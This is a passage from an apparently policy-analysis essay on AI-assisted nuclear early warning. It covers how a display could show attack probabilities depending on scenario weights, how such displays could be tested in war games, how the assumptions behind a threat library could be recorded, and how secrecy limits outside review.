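If officials do want a verdict, the system can show how it changes with the scenario weights. In the earlier five-missile example, after the radar agreed with the satellites, the probability of an attack was 0.005%, 50% or 82%, depending on the planners' weights. The arithmetic behind those figures reduces to a simple rule, where s is the share of real attacks that would be limited:

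odds of a real attack ≈ 5 × s

The odds are even when s, the share of attacks that would be small, is 20%. The display could therefore state that an attack is more likely than not if more than one attack in five would be small. An officer can understand and dispute that statement far more easily than "50%" alone. The factor of 5 still depends on assumptions about false alarms and how many missiles a limited attack would involve.

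A range from 0.005% to 82% would be little use to a President with less than ten minutes to decide, and reading extra explanation takes time. Johnson cites a 2024 Taiwan crisis game, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in which leaders delayed decisions to examine the reasoning behind AI recommendations. Delay would have been harmless or even helpful in many nuclear alarms, but advisers could avoid much of it by arguing about s in peacetime.

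Engineers would have to test these displays on real crews. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* states that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, which makes exercises and war games crucial. The experimental games that Rautenbach recommends would suit these tests, because they are simple enough to play dozens or hundreds of times while changing one thing, such as whether players have AI support. Researchers could show some crews a named attack, others only counts and tracks, and others the "unfamiliar" answer, then compare how often each group misjudged the same invented attack.

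### Written assumptions and secrecy

The builders of a threat library could keep a written record of the assumptions behind it. For each scenario, the record would give the author, date, evidence, purpose and the reason for the weight it was given. It would also list the attacks that planners rejected and explain why. In the earlier example of a fictional missile, the record would have preserved the analyst's doubt about the three warheads. Reviewers could also check whether a scenario was so large because it came from an old study of how many weapons would survive.

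The documentation that the Defense Innovation Unit requires of bidders would let the government check a supplier. It would be less effective at exposing beliefs that the government and the supplier share, because people rarely write down an assumption they don't know they are making. For example, a planner who had never heard anyone question the belief that a nuclear war would grow out of a conventional one might not think to record it.

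Outside reviewers are more likely to notice such omissions, but secrecy is a serious obstacle to outside review. A published score for each held-out family would help an enemy even more than a published list of expected attacks. Secrecy also limits the tools planners can use. League and Dawson, who work at Livermore, note that analysts have difficulty running classified scenarios on AI companies' hosted services. Analysts can avoid that problem by storing a model on their own computers, but they may lose access to the newest versions.

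Governments could give a small group of outsiders full access to the secret library of attacks, as the US Congress does with GAO's auditors, and publish only the reviewers' general conclusions. Universities could build an open library of invented attacks and test the methods on it, so that at least the procedures would receive public criticism. An open library would not show what is in the secret one, and it might lead language models and foreign planners to repeat its contents.

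The case for secrecy also depends on the kind of attack. A country planning a disarming strike would gain from knowing that a classifier could not recognise its plan. But a country that fires a demonstration shot wants the other side to recognise it, and may fire again at a more valuable target if the classifier labels the shot "no attack". Nuclear powers could therefore tell one another whether their warning systems can recognise such a shot. An enemy might then try to disguise the start of a larger attack as a demonstration, but the disguise would fail once hundreds more missiles followed.
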